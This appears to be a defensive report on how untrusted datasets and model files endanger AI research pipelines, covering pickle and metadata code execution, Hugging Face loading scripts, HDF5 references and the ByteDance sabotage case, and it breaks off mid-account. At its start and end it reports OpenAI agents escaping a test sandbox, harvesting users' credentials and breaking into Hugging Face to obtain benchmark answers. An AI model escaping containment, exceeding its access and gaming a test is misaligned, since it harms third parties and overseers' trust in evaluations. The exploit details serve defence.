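# Securing AI Research Pipelines Against Untrusted Training Data

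## How untrusted data can take over a research pipeline

In July 2026 an intruder broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website (the Hub) where people share AI models and datasets. The intruder got in by uploading a dataset that exploited the software Hugging Face uses to open datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder then collected keys to other internal systems. OpenAI (2026) later identified the intruder as a group of its own AI models, which had escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills.

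A research pipeline is the chain of systems that fetches, checks, converts and stores data, then trains and evaluates models on it. Much of the data that enters it is untrusted, meaning that the laboratory did not make it and cannot vouch for it. This includes datasets, model files and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Even opening an untrusted file carries risk, because a program has to interpret every file it opens, and a person who knows how the program works can build a file that makes it do so incorrectly.

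### One dataset from upload to evaluation

Suppose a physics teacher uploads ten thousand exam questions with worked answers to the Hub as ordinary tables, and there is nothing wrong with the data. She needs a credential to do this, which is a password, key or token that proves identity to a system. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three kinds of token. A read token gives read access to every repository (the folder that holds one model or dataset) that its owner can read, a write token also allows changes, and a fine-grained token covers only the resources its owner picks.

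Hugging Face's systems are the first to open her files. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a malware scanner checks every file each time someone saves a change. The scanner needs little more than permission to read the files and record the results.

The Hub also notifies a second service, the dataset viewer, which lets visitors browse a dataset on a web page. According to Hugging Face's *Developer guide* to the viewer, every new or changed dataset adds a job to a queue. A data worker, a server process that automatically opens, converts or previews datasets, picks up the job, so no employee decides whether to open the physics questions. According to Hugging Face's *Server infrastructure*, the worker finds out how the dataset is divided, reads the first 100 rows for the preview, then downloads the dataset, converts it to Parquet (a table format suited to large-scale analysis) and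 publishes the converted copy on the Hub. For very large datasets, Hugging Face automatically converts only the first 5 gigabytes.

The worker opens the teacher's files with a loader, software that reads a dataset or model file and turns it into objects a program can use. The loader runs with all of the worker's access, which can be extensive. Hugging Face's documentation for the code that its services and workers share lists settings for a Hub token that opens restricted datasets, the addresses of the databases that hold the queue and the finished results, a pair of keys for cloud storage, and a private key for signing web links. Most of these settings are empty by default, so a given worker may not hold them all. Publishing the Parquet copy also requires permission to write to the Hub.

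The worker runs in a container, which holds a program and everything it needs. The operating system keeps the container separate from other programs on the same machine. Hugging Face runs its containers on a cluster, a group of machines that management software treats as one large computer, starting containers wherever there is room. The machines therefore share a manager and some credentials. Someone who breaks out of one container, or finds the cluster's credentials inside it, may be able to reach the other machines, which security engineers call lateral movement.

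Suppose an AI laboratory now wants to train on the questions. A download job fetches them, quite possibly with a researcher's read token in its settings. The public dataset doesn't require a token, but the same job may also fetch private models, which do. Unless the researcher chose a fine-grained token, it gives access to every private repository in the organisation that the researcher can read.

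Cleaning comes next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual steps: favour better sources, convert everything to plain text, remove duplicates, and select for safety and ethical limits. Each step adds another program that opens the teacher's files. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes running these steps on clusters of ordinary processors and graphics chips, which find duplicates and run smaller models to evaluate the text. The clusters all read from and write to common storage. A job on such a cluster needs a storage credential. Unless someone restricts it, the credential used to fetch ten thousand physics questions also gives access to the rest of the collection.

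Laboratories also "decontaminate" their data by removing training text that overlaps with the tests they plan to use, since a model trained on the answers scores too well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, lists this step next to the removal of duplicates. The cleaning system needs access to the tests to make the comparison, so a machine that opens untrusted files may also be able to read the tests.

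By the time training starts, the teacher's questions amount to a few million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), compared with the 23.8 trillion on which Reflection trained its Beam model. The training job has credentials to read the data and write the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the finished model. If it uploads the result to the Hub, it also has a write token, a credential that permits uploads.

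Suppose the laboratory held back five hundred of the questions as a benchmark, which an evaluation platform then opens. *Server environment variables*, part of the manual for an evaluation platform that the research group METR built, lists settings for a certificate that lets the platform control the container software on another machine, and for a token to the registry that stores container images. The platform uses another access token to fetch its test tasks, and METR notes that a task can include a large file, such as a training dataset.

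Models under evaluation often write and run programs themselves, so laboratories put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever runs inside it. A sandbox with no connections would be safest, but many tasks need software from outside. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, each training or evaluation run had its own container, and an internal mirror supplied software packages so that containers did not have to contact public sites. The mirror was meant partly to control egress, the network traffic leaving a protected environment. Many of the containers used the same credential to access it.

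### Three routes of harm

The threat model describes who might attack, what they can do, and what they want. It determines which links in this chain need the most protection. A thief who wants a rival's weights needs to get data out, while a saboteur may only need to get data in. Either could start with a dataset like the teacher's, altered in one of three ways.

**The data makes the loader run code.** In this attack, called code execution, an attacker's instructions run on someone else's machine. A mistake in the loader can allow this, but often the loader is working as designed. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) explains that a new kind of model may combine its weights in a way that existing software does not support, so its developers ship a program along with the weights. Some datasets have likewise come with a loading script that runs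 on the user's machine. Pickle, Python's format for saving objects, can also run code when a file is opened, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* points out that most documentation therefore warns against opening pickle files from untrusted sources. In each case, the code runs with the privileges of the person or process that opened the file.

An everyday comparison is having a wardrobe delivered by a fitter who assembles it in the house. Nearly all fitters do the job and leave, but the household has still let in a stranger who can open any unlocked door.

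**The data makes the loader disclose files it should not read.** This attack runs no foreign program. Among its files, the dataset lists one that is actually on the loader's machine, such as a file of passwords. The loader reads whatever is listed, so it treats that file as part of the dataset and returns its contents along with the rows. A check that looks only for malicious code would find nothing to block.

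Exposing a worker's local files can be nearly as bad as code execution, because those files may include its credentials. In its first disclosure in July, Hugging Face described both of the intruder's entry points as ways of running code. But according to its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), one exposed local files, including secrets, and the other ran code.

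**Data poisoning changes the trained model without running any code.** An attacker plants training examples that alter how the model behaves, while every program in the pipeline works as it should. For example, someone could rewrite a few of the worked answers in the teacher's dataset, and the tables would still open and convert without errors. A model trained on that data might answer most questions correctly and go wrong only on those related to the altered answers.

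The first two routes threaten the machine, and the damage can begin within seconds of opening the file. Isolation helps against them because an isolated loader has access to little that an attacker could steal. It does nothing about poisoned examples, since the model still trains on them. The routes can also be combined: an intruder who gains code execution on a worker with write access might alter other people's datasets, so that users download poisoned data from a source they trust. Hugging Face reported no evidence that this had happened to public models or datasets in July.

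### What an attacker could take or spoil

Model weights are the most obvious target. Whoever steals them gets the product of all the work that went into them, and the last phase of Beam's training alone occupied about 10,500 graphics chips for four weeks. A thief can copy the weights endlessly and retrain a copy to drop its safeguards, and the owner cannot recall the copies. Stealing Beam's weights after release would be pointless because Reflection gives them away, but a tampered file would go to everyone who downloads it. An intruder can also do harm without changing anything, because the laboratory may no longer be able to trust the weights. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, and no one can tell by looking whether a few of them are wrong. A laboratory that finds an intruder had write access, and has no reliable record to compare against, may have to go back to an older copy or train again.

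The integrity of evaluations is a less familiar target, but it was the target of the July intrusion. OpenAI says its models broke into Hugging Face to find the solutions to the test they were taking. Stolen answers make a model look more capable than it is, while altered questions or recorded scores can make results too high or too low. For a test of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is probably the worse mistake. OpenAI uses such tests before releasing a model to decide what safeguards it needs. If the people making that decision stop trusting the scores, they have to guess, or delay the release and test again.

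Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and to check whether they do. Data theft matters here mostly because it can expose unpublished tests. If a test for deceptive behaviour leaks into training data, a model could do well on it either because it is honest or because it has learned the test. Altering a handful of examples might make a useless safety method look effective, or leave a bad habit in the model that the researchers believe they have corrected. If other groups build on the finding and the data later turns out to be suspect, they have to work out which of their own results depended on it. *AI Data Security*, guidance that the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued in May 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners, says more generally that the accuracy and trustworthiness of an AI system's output depend on the security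 of its data.

### Why researchers accept foreign data

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) summarizes the same guidance, which lists the data supply chain as one of three main categories of risk and starts from the premise that AI systems rely on large external datasets. The guidance treats it as unrealistic for a laboratory to avoid these risks by using only data it made itself.

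The most obvious reason laboratories train on untrusted data is that they need more text than they could write or read themselves. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) extracted 50 billion usable tokens from one dump of a public web archive, a quarter more than an earlier method. At that rate, Beam's training data would require about 476 such dumps.

Specialised data has the same problem on a smaller scale. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 500,000 public datasets and 2 million public models on the Hub in 2025, and datasets for robotics alone grew from 1,145 to 26,991 in a year. A robotics group that refused all of them would have to film its own robots for every task. Checking only the 200 most downloaded models would cover 49.6% of model downloads, but the other half are spread over a vast number of files that few people have looked at.

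Research pipelines also rely on shared benchmarks. Gowtham and colleagues trained a model on their data and compared it with models trained on two rival collections, using MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Their model scored 32.14%, against 31.98% and 29.88% for the others. The 0.16-percentage-point gap to the nearer rival is meaningful only if all three models were given exactly the same test. A private test would be safer to open but useless for this comparison. Such a narrow gap also suggests that very little tampering could reverse a ranking.

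The last reason is reproducibility, which means that other researchers can repeat a piece of work and get the same result. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese language model trained on about 20 billion tokens of openly licensed text from an existing web collection, legal documents and Wikipedia. Its developers stored every piece with its source, a language tag and a quality score. This record of where the data came from and what was done to it is called its provenance. Outsiders can use it to audit the mixture, but not to determine whether each web page was trustworthy to begin with. The research institute Ai2 goes further than most and publishes its training data, intermediate versions of its models and its evaluations, which anyone checking its results has to open. People have downloaded these files and Ai2's models more than 50 million times since spring 2024.

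## Model files that run code when opened

While a model is training, its weights are objects in memory, along with the network's settings and a record of training progress. The computer clears that memory when the program stops. To keep the model, the program has to convert these objects into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialization, and write the bytes to disk. Loading the model later converts the bytes back into objects.

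A program can save a table of numbers by writing down its size and then the numbers in order. Objects that a programmer has defined are harder to save, because no file format can list every possible kind in advance. Python's pickle format handles them by storing a short program that names the functions to call, and the values to give them, to rebuild each object. Opening the file runs that program. The functions normally create things like the layers of a neural network, but Python's loader will call any function the file names, including one that deletes files or contacts a server.

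Pickle is common in AI research largely because of PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build and train neural networks. PyTorch's file format is a container with pickle files inside it, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Laboratories therefore handle pickle whenever they exchange checkpoints, the snapshots a training job saves so that it can resume after a crash. Researchers also pickle cleaned datasets to avoid repeating hours of processing, and share the files with colleagues.

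Hugging Face developed an alternative called safetensors. A safetensors file can hold only weights and one block of descriptive text (metadata). It contains no instructions for rebuilding objects, so reading the weights only requires copying numbers into memory. However, developers have to describe the rest of the model, such as the number and type of its layers, in some other way.

### Malicious files on Hugging Face

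*Models Are Codes* (2024), a study of malicious code on model-hosting sites, cites reports of it on Hugging Face going back to 2022. Attackers can take over a developer's account, exploit weaknesses in how a site checks uploads, or disguise malicious code as an ordinary part of a model. Later reports of individual files are more specific, though the numbers are small.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face. According to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*, each contained a reverse shell, which makes the victim's machine connect to the attacker's and run the commands it receives. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* says the malicious code linked to web shells, another tool for controlling a machine remotely. Neither model seems to have been part of a serious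 campaign. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the one the researchers examined looked like a test of the method. Its creator had compressed it in a way that PyTorch's standard loading function cannot read, so few people are likely to have run the code by accident.

The files described in *From .pth to p0wned*, by another security company, Rapid7, look more like tools for a real attack. Rapid7 found four PyTorch files under a single Hugging Face account. Opening them made the computer download and run other programs, including a remote access trojan, which lets an outsider run commands and copy files. The trojan contacted its operator through a commercial service that hid the location of the operator's server. The operator had built the trojan with VShell, a tool made for authorised security tests that suspected Chinese state-sponsored groups have also used. Copies of VShell circulate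 freely, so its use is weak evidence of who uploaded the files.

Two of the four files were only 495 bytes long, too small to hold a usable model, so they were unlikely to have attracted anyone looking for a good one. The uploader may have planned to send people a link, or may have wanted a respectable website to store the files on. Rapid7 names no victims. Hugging Face was already displaying a warning about the files when Rapid7 looked at them. That warning would help a person browsing the site, but probably not a laboratory whose download job fetches models by name.

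### Why scanners miss some files

A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them and checks which functions they name. It must first recognise the file as a pickle. Hugging Face's own scanner, Picklescan, apparently failed to recognise the ReversingLabs models as pickles because of their unusual compression. Two other scanners on the site, ProtectAI and ClamAV, also reported no problem.

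Picklescan's more basic limitation, which heise online also describes, is that it works from a list of functions known to be dangerous. Python and its add-on libraries contain an enormous number of functions, and an attacker needs only one harmful function missing from the list.

The alternative is to list what is allowed. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a scanner that flags any file using components outside a list of those that model files legitimately need, which the company's staff reviewed by hand. They tested it on clean files from public Hugging Face repositories and on malicious files they made by adding harmful code to some of the clean ones. The scanner caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. Because Trail of Bits made the malicious files itself, the perfect score is weak evidence about attacks that nobody has thought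 of yet. The list of permitted components is a better reason for confidence, since it doesn't depend on predicting the attack. False alarms are still a practical problem. At a 1% error rate, a site that scanned a million clean files would wrongly flag about 10,000, and users who see too many false warnings may start to ignore the real ones.

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) takes a third approach and trains a classifier to recognise malicious files from the structure and content of their pickle instructions. It is partly a response to PickleBall, an earlier defence that works out a separate policy for each software library. PickleBall needs a complicated setup and a supply of models already verified as harmless. A trained classifier needs neither, but it can misjudge files unlike those it was trained on. Ohayon and his colleagues also observe that sites such as Hugging Face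 increasingly distribute pickle-based files.

Unit 42 reports that PyTorch now loads only weights by default and uses a list of approved functions to limit what a pickle inside a model file can call. This protects researchers even when a scanner misses malicious code. They can still turn the restriction off, and may have reason to if their project depends on old checkpoints.

The restricted mode may itself have a flaw. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, reports that a malformed file could make PyTorch read and write memory outside the area set aside for it, even with the restriction on. Cherny, who works for the security vendor Cato Networks, says the flaw allows code execution, but her article explains the memory error without showing a complete attack. She reported the flaw on 23 December 2025, and PyTorch's security team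 closed the report as out of scope five weeks later. She lists no fix.

### How metadata brought code execution back

In January 2026 Unit 42 described a weakness in three libraries that load models. Two of them accepted weights only in safetensors files.

Weights can't be used without a description of the network they belong to, which developers often store as metadata. All three libraries passed this description to Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta, which builds the parts listed in it. The libraries needed Hydra only to build their own components, but it could call any function, and they did not check which one the metadata specified. Anyone who could edit a model's metadata could therefore make the loader run code of their choosing, just as with a malicious pickle.

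| Library and publisher | Purpose | Format of the weights | Use on Hugging Face | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | Building many kinds of AI model | PyTorch or safetensors | Over 700 models | Releases before 2.3.2, apparently back to at least 2020 |
| Uni2TS (Salesforce) | Forecasting from series of measurements | safetensors only | Hundreds of thousands of downloads | Code from before 31 July 2025 |
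| FlexTok (Apple and the Swiss university EPFL) | Processing images | safetensors only | Tens of thousands of downloads | Code from before the June 2025 update |

In Uni2TS, the dangerous text was in a settings file that accompanies the weights. The safetensors file itself was harmless, so a scanner that examined only that file would have correctly passed it. FlexTok could also read its settings from the metadata block inside the safetensors file, so even a model consisting of a single safetensors file could carry the attack.

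Palo Alto Networks told the developers in April 2025, and all three teams responded by letting the metadata name only items on an approved list. NVIDIA's NeMo first compares the name with a list of trusted packages, then looks up what the name refers to and checks that too, because a name can begin with a trusted package's name and still refer to something outside that package. Hydra's maintainers added a warning to their documentation and wrote a list of blocked functions, which Unit 42 found easy to evade. As of January 2026, they had not included that list in a release.

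As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used these weaknesses. Few other people were in a position to notice one, because Hugging Face did not flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe or make their metadata easy for users to inspect. The same pattern may exist in other libraries. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face rely on, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Using Hydra does not make a library vulnerable, but each of these libraries has to handle metadata carefully.

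NeMo had further problems after version 2.3.2. Hugging Face's software runs the programs that come with some models only if the user gives permission. Cherny found that several of NeMo's import tools gave that permission automatically, without telling the user. She reported this in September 2025, and NVIDIA accepted the report in February 2026. In July 2026, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw, this one in how NeMo reads checkpoints. NVIDIA has issued an update for it.

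The case for safetensors is still strong. The ReversingLabs and Rapid7 files all depended on pickle, so a laboratory that accepted only safetensors would have rejected them all. Cherny also recommends the format and advises loading models in a sandbox, away from production credentials. Switching formats removes the easiest attack, but the laboratory still has to trust the program that reads the file and everything that program does with the metadata. Old checkpoints are also difficult to switch, because converting a pickle to safetensors normally means opening the pickle first.

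### The ByteDance case

A safe format also does not protect against weights that someone has deliberately changed. Former employees have alleged that this happened in 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The company, the man it accused and his former colleagues give very different accounts of the case.

In October 2024 ByteDance announced that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that the intern was on the company's advertising technology team. ByteDance said the episode had not affected its commercial projects, online operations or large language models.

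ByteDance then sued the former intern. Mo and Goh (2024), reporting for Reuters, named him as Tian Keyu and wrote that the company was seeking 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages. Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, reported that the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing had accepted the case. ByteDance also wanted a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses, according to TechNode (2024). It alleged that Tian had tampered with the project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. The company said he had repeatedly denied involvement.

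The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of the damages sought, and rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). ByteDance appealed, and 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) confirmed in mid-October 2026 that the appeal was still undecided. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that Tian also had to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so the payment and the forfeited wages may overlap.

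How the interference worked is much less certain. Wu (2024) relays a report from the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern exploited a weakness in Hugging Face to insert destructive code into the team's shared models. A malicious pickle would fit that description, but Wu does not identify the weakness. The company statements reported by the BBC, Chen and Reuters do not mention Hugging Face.

In October 2026, Tian admitted on a podcast that he had interfered with another intern's experiments about five times over about ten days, using a program GPT had helped him write to stop or stall them. He said he was angry that this intern had been shutting down other people's jobs.

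His former colleagues responded with a document that describes something far more serious. They say the trouble began in March 2024, lasted until the end of July and affected two projects. According to 凤凰网's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), they allege that someone altered the weights in the team's shared copy of T5, a language model that one project used to interpret text. They say training recovered only after the project's author downloaded a new copy from Hugging Face. If this is right, Hugging Face supplied the clean file, which is almost the reverse of Jiemian's report. The colleagues also describe scripts that used administrator rights to replace parts of PyTorch and made the resulting failures look like random faults.

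Three people signed the document. 凤凰网 checked their public profiles and found that two were joint first authors on the second project, a video generator called Goku. Those two therefore probably saw the failures themselves, but that does not prove who or what caused them. When the document appeared, neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to its new allegations.

The size of the loss is just as unclear. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated". Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, gives $10 million in damage as a fact in the headline but traces the number to social media posts in the article. The 8 million yuan in the lawsuit better indicates what ByteDance thought it could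 claim. Legal experts cited by TechNode said this amount was in line with the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power, but the court did not award it.

If the former colleagues are right about the T5 weights, storing them as safetensors would have made no difference, because altered weights load just as the originals do. The team lacked a quick way to tell that its shared copy no longer matched the published one, and a signature on the original file could have provided it.

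## Hugging Face's dataset loading scripts and their removal

For years, many datasets on Hugging Face came with programs called loading scripts. The company's datasets library, which researchers use to download and prepare data, fetched these scripts and ran them on the user's machine. Hugging Face ended support for them in July 2025, in version 4.0.0 of the library.

### Why datasets came with programs

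The library's main attraction is that one line of code loads a dataset, whoever made it. By 2021 it covered more than 650 datasets and had more than 250 contributors, according to Hugging Face's *HuggingFace community-driven open-source library of datasets*. The datasets' creators had stored them in whatever way suited them, so someone had to handle the differences before they could all be loaded the same way.

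Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script* advised contributors to write a script if their files were in a format the library could not read, or if the data needed complicated preparation. Its worked example is SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The script downloads two files from SQuAD's website, one for training and one for checking a model during development, and labels them as separate parts of the dataset (called splits). Both files nest questions inside paragraphs and paragraphs inside articles, and the script turns each question into one row of a table. Scripts could also offer several versions of a dataset. For SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, the user named one test and the script prepared only that one.

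This was convenient, but a malicious script could have copied the user's private files or credentials and still returned a correct table. Users had little reason to suspect this. In an earlier edition of Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script*, the command for loading a dataset with a script does not mention running code.

Hugging Face did warn people elsewhere, in a disclaimer in the library's description. It asked users to read a script before running it and to "pin" the dataset, which means always loading the same saved revision so that later changes by its owner have no effect. Pinning only partly protected users, because a script could download files from any website, and the website's owner could still change those files. The library could detect a changed file by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with a recorded one. Hugging Face's *Build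 and load* lists that check as off by default.

### From a warning to removal

| Version of the library | Release date | What happened when a user loaded a dataset with a script |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.16.0 | Until December 2023 | The script ran without asking permission |
| 2.16.0 | December 2023 | The library used a Parquet copy if it could, and otherwise ran the script and showed a warning |
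| 2.20.0 | June 2024 | The script ran only if the user had given permission |
| 4.0.0 | July 2025 | Loading failed with an error |

Hugging Face also had its own servers to protect. The online viewer had to run a dataset's script to preview its rows, so someone could run a program on Hugging Face's machines by uploading it. In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, the company said it had disabled the viewer for these datasets "because some people were abusing it", but did not describe the abuse. The post is undated, but Hugging Face's *Releases* lists a change called "dataset viewer requires no-script" in version 2.17.0, from early 2024. Owners who wanted their preview back had to remove the script and switch to a supported format.

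Hugging Face introduced a setting called trust_remote_code for people using the library on their own machines. Hugging Face's *huggingface/datasets 2.16.0* explains that users could turn it on to accept a dataset's code and stop the warning. They could also configure a machine to refuse such code by default, although a researcher could still turn the setting on for a particular dataset. Hugging Face planned to require permission in the next major release, 3.0.0, but did so earlier by removing the default "yes" in version 2.20.0.

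The Parquet copies let people load most older script datasets without running the scripts. From version 2.17.0, however, the library ignored the Parquet copy if the user asked for a particular revision, presumably because the copy matched only the latest one. Users who followed the advice to pin a dataset therefore got the script, which ran with only a warning until version 2.20.0.

Version 2.19.0, released in spring 2024, added a tool that converted a script dataset to Parquet and sent the result to its owner as a proposed change. Owners had more than a year to accept such a change before Hugging Face released version 4.0.0, which ended support for scripts. The release notes list this as "Remove scripts altogether". Version 4.0.0 also removed the trust_remote_code setting because there were no longer any scripts for it to permit.

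### What stopped loading

Many owners had not converted their datasets by then. GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, was among those affected, as NelsonGc told its maintainers in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*. One maintainer replied that they had not had time to change it and invited someone else to do so. Another user then contributed a Parquet version, but GAIA was awkward to convert because its questions come with many kinds of attachments, including PDFs, images and tables, and the library had no column type that could open such a mixture automatically. The user suggested keeping a column with the location of each original file, so that people could fetch the attachments themselves. This removes the script, but whoever runs the benchmark still has to open a stranger's PDFs with another program.

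CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text used to train models to recognise names, also failed, as did some tutorials that beginners were following. According to Hugging Face's copy of the library's issue list, a user reported the same error in September 2025 for BigPatent, a collection of patents. Someone replied by asking the dataset's owner to accept a conversion. These examples don't show how many datasets broke in total, but GAIA and CoNLL-2003 were widely used, and even they depended on a volunteer finding the time to fix them.

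People who needed their data that day got two kinds of advice. One was to use a converted copy. In the thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, someone recommended a copy of CoNLL-2003 under the account lhoestq, which belongs to one of the library's main developers. That copy was a reasonable choice, but someone given such advice may not know why. In *raw_datasets = load_dataset(“conll2003”)*, a user given the same recommendation asked what adding the account name had to do with the error. Adding the name made the library load a different repository, owned by someone else. A user who accepts any copy that loads could easily end up with one that somebody has altered.

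The other advice was to install an older version of the library. The thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* suggests any version below 4.0.0, and adds that some users may have to downgrade a second Hugging Face library to match. This works because older versions still run scripts, but it also brings back the risk that Hugging Face had just removed. The downgrade normally applies to a whole project, so a researcher who downgrades for one trusted benchmark can then run scripts from every other dataset the project loads. Version 3.6.0, one of the last before the change, still required permission to run a script, while a project that had stayed on 2.19 would get only the warning.

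### Whether permission protected researchers

Anyone who stays on an old version relies on trust_remote_code. The setting helped people who did not know that a dataset could contain a program. From version 2.20.0, it also prevented unattended download jobs from running newly added scripts without permission.

The setting helped much less when a researcher needed a particular dataset. They had to run the script or do without the data, and the setting did not show whether the script was safe. They could read the script first, but that took time and some skill. Turning on the setting took a few seconds, so many people probably just did that.

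Two changes that users proposed on Hugging Face show how asking for permission to run a dataset's code could become meaningless. ZeroCommand, in *add trust remote code*, proposed writing the permission into a text classification tool, so that it would cover every dataset named to the tool and the people choosing the datasets would never be asked. The import tools in NVIDIA's NeMo similarly gave permission automatically for models. nnp2923, in *Update openwebtext.py with trust_remote_code*, proposed putting the permission inside the loading script of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. This could not have worked, because the library needs permission before it runs the script. If it had worked, it would have been worse, since any attacker could have granted permission on the victim's behalf. Two proposals are too few to show how common such mistakes were, but both are easy to make when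 trying to get rid of an error.

Some users still preferred the setting. In August 2025 one asked for it to stay, calling a default of "no" a "nice balance", according to Hugging Face's copy of the issue list. They had a point, because a team that wrote its own script gains nothing from a ban on it. Version 4.0.0 still lets that team directly run the code that builds a dataset, as users worked out in the thread about downgrading. The library no longer downloads a stranger's program and runs it in the same step. A researcher who needs an old script can download it, read it and run it in a sandbox, and the extra effort makes it harder to run someone else's code without noticing.

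### Formats without scripts

Datasets must now use declarative formats, which describe the data and leave the method of reading it to the library. Parquet is the usual choice, but CSV, JSON, and folders of images or sound recordings are also supported. The library has its own loader for each format and selects one based on the file extensions. Owners can define splits in a short block of settings in the dataset's description, whereas before they might have written a program.

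The drawback is that someone has to write and maintain a loader for every format. According to Hugging Face, the library had no loader for CoNLL-style files until version 5.0.0, almost a year after CoNLL-2003 had stopped loading. The same release added loaders for 3D shapes and for records of AI agents' actions. Each loader is more code that reads untrusted files, but Hugging Face's developers can review it and fix it for everyone at once.

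In September 2025, two months after removing scripts, Hugging Face added support for HDF5 in version 4.1.0 of its datasets library. Scientists use this format to store large collections of measurements in one file, arranged in groups like folders. The library turns each field into a column of a table. The following month, Hugging Face added streaming for HDF5 files, so users could start reading one without downloading all of it.

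An HDF5 file does not need a loading script, but it can name a separate file as the source of the data for one of its tables, and the software reading it will then get the data from there. This lets a laboratory use raw measurements that already fill several disks without copying them. It is dangerous when a stranger wrote the HDF5 file, because the separate file may be a private one on the machine that opens it. Heber (2026), who directs the HDF Group, the organisation behind the format, reports that the July 2026 intruder used this feature against Hugging Face's dataset service. Hugging Face did not mention HDF5 in its first disclosure, and the timing of version 4.1.0 does not show that the library's new loader was responsible.

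The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* disputes that this was a flaw in HDF5. The feature dates from 1998, the intruder's files were valid, and the HDF5 software read them as documented. On this view, the mistake was to open strangers' files in a service that had access to secrets, and updating HDF5 would not have corrected it. That seems right about the service, but others who accept HDF5 files can refuse the feature only if they know it exists. The same is true of links to other files, tables assembled from several files, and plugins that the software loads while reading. The HDF Group accepts some responsibility and is working on a mode for untrusted files that would block outside references by default where appropriate.

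Much simpler formats can have the same problem. An image dataset may be a folder of pictures with a table of their file names and captions. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that the datasets library did not check that these names referred to files inside the folder. A malicious dataset could therefore name any file on the user's machine, and the library would include its contents when the user saved the dataset or uploaded it to the Hub. A researcher who cleaned up such a dataset and shared it could have published their own password file. OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* describes another flaw in how the library unpacks compressed archives when several people share a storage folder. An attacker could use it to overwrite files elsewhere on the machine and possibly to run code.

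Hugging Face fixed the file name flaw after version 5.0.0, and the library had reached version 5.2.0 by November 2026 (Hugging Face, *datasets 5.2.0*, 2026). OSV lists version 3.6.0 as affected, so researchers who went back to that version to keep using an old loading script do not have the fix.

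## The July 2026 intrusion through Hugging Face's dataset workers

Most of what outsiders know about the July 2026 intrusion comes from the two companies involved, Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a much more detailed timeline, followed on 27 July, and OpenAI released its technical report on 26 August. Hugging Face worked from its own logs and records the intruder had left on an outside computer. OpenAI could also read what its models had written while they worked. Both companies give times in UTC.

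The intrusion grew out of a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran its models as agents that could run programs and keep working on a task without a person directing them. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop people from using its models for hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, also took part.

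From 8 July, agents reached the public internet through a flaw in the internal service that supplied their software packages. They were looking for the answers to ExploitGym and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. The test environment had no second barrier independent of that service.

### The file that made a worker return its own secrets

The agents needed an account to publish a dataset. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by outside researchers, reports that some agents tried to build programs to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated sign-ups. On 10 July an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, so the agents no longer needed to sign up. It checked that the credentials gave write access and posted them to a message board the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems,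 where agents working on other tasks could use them too.

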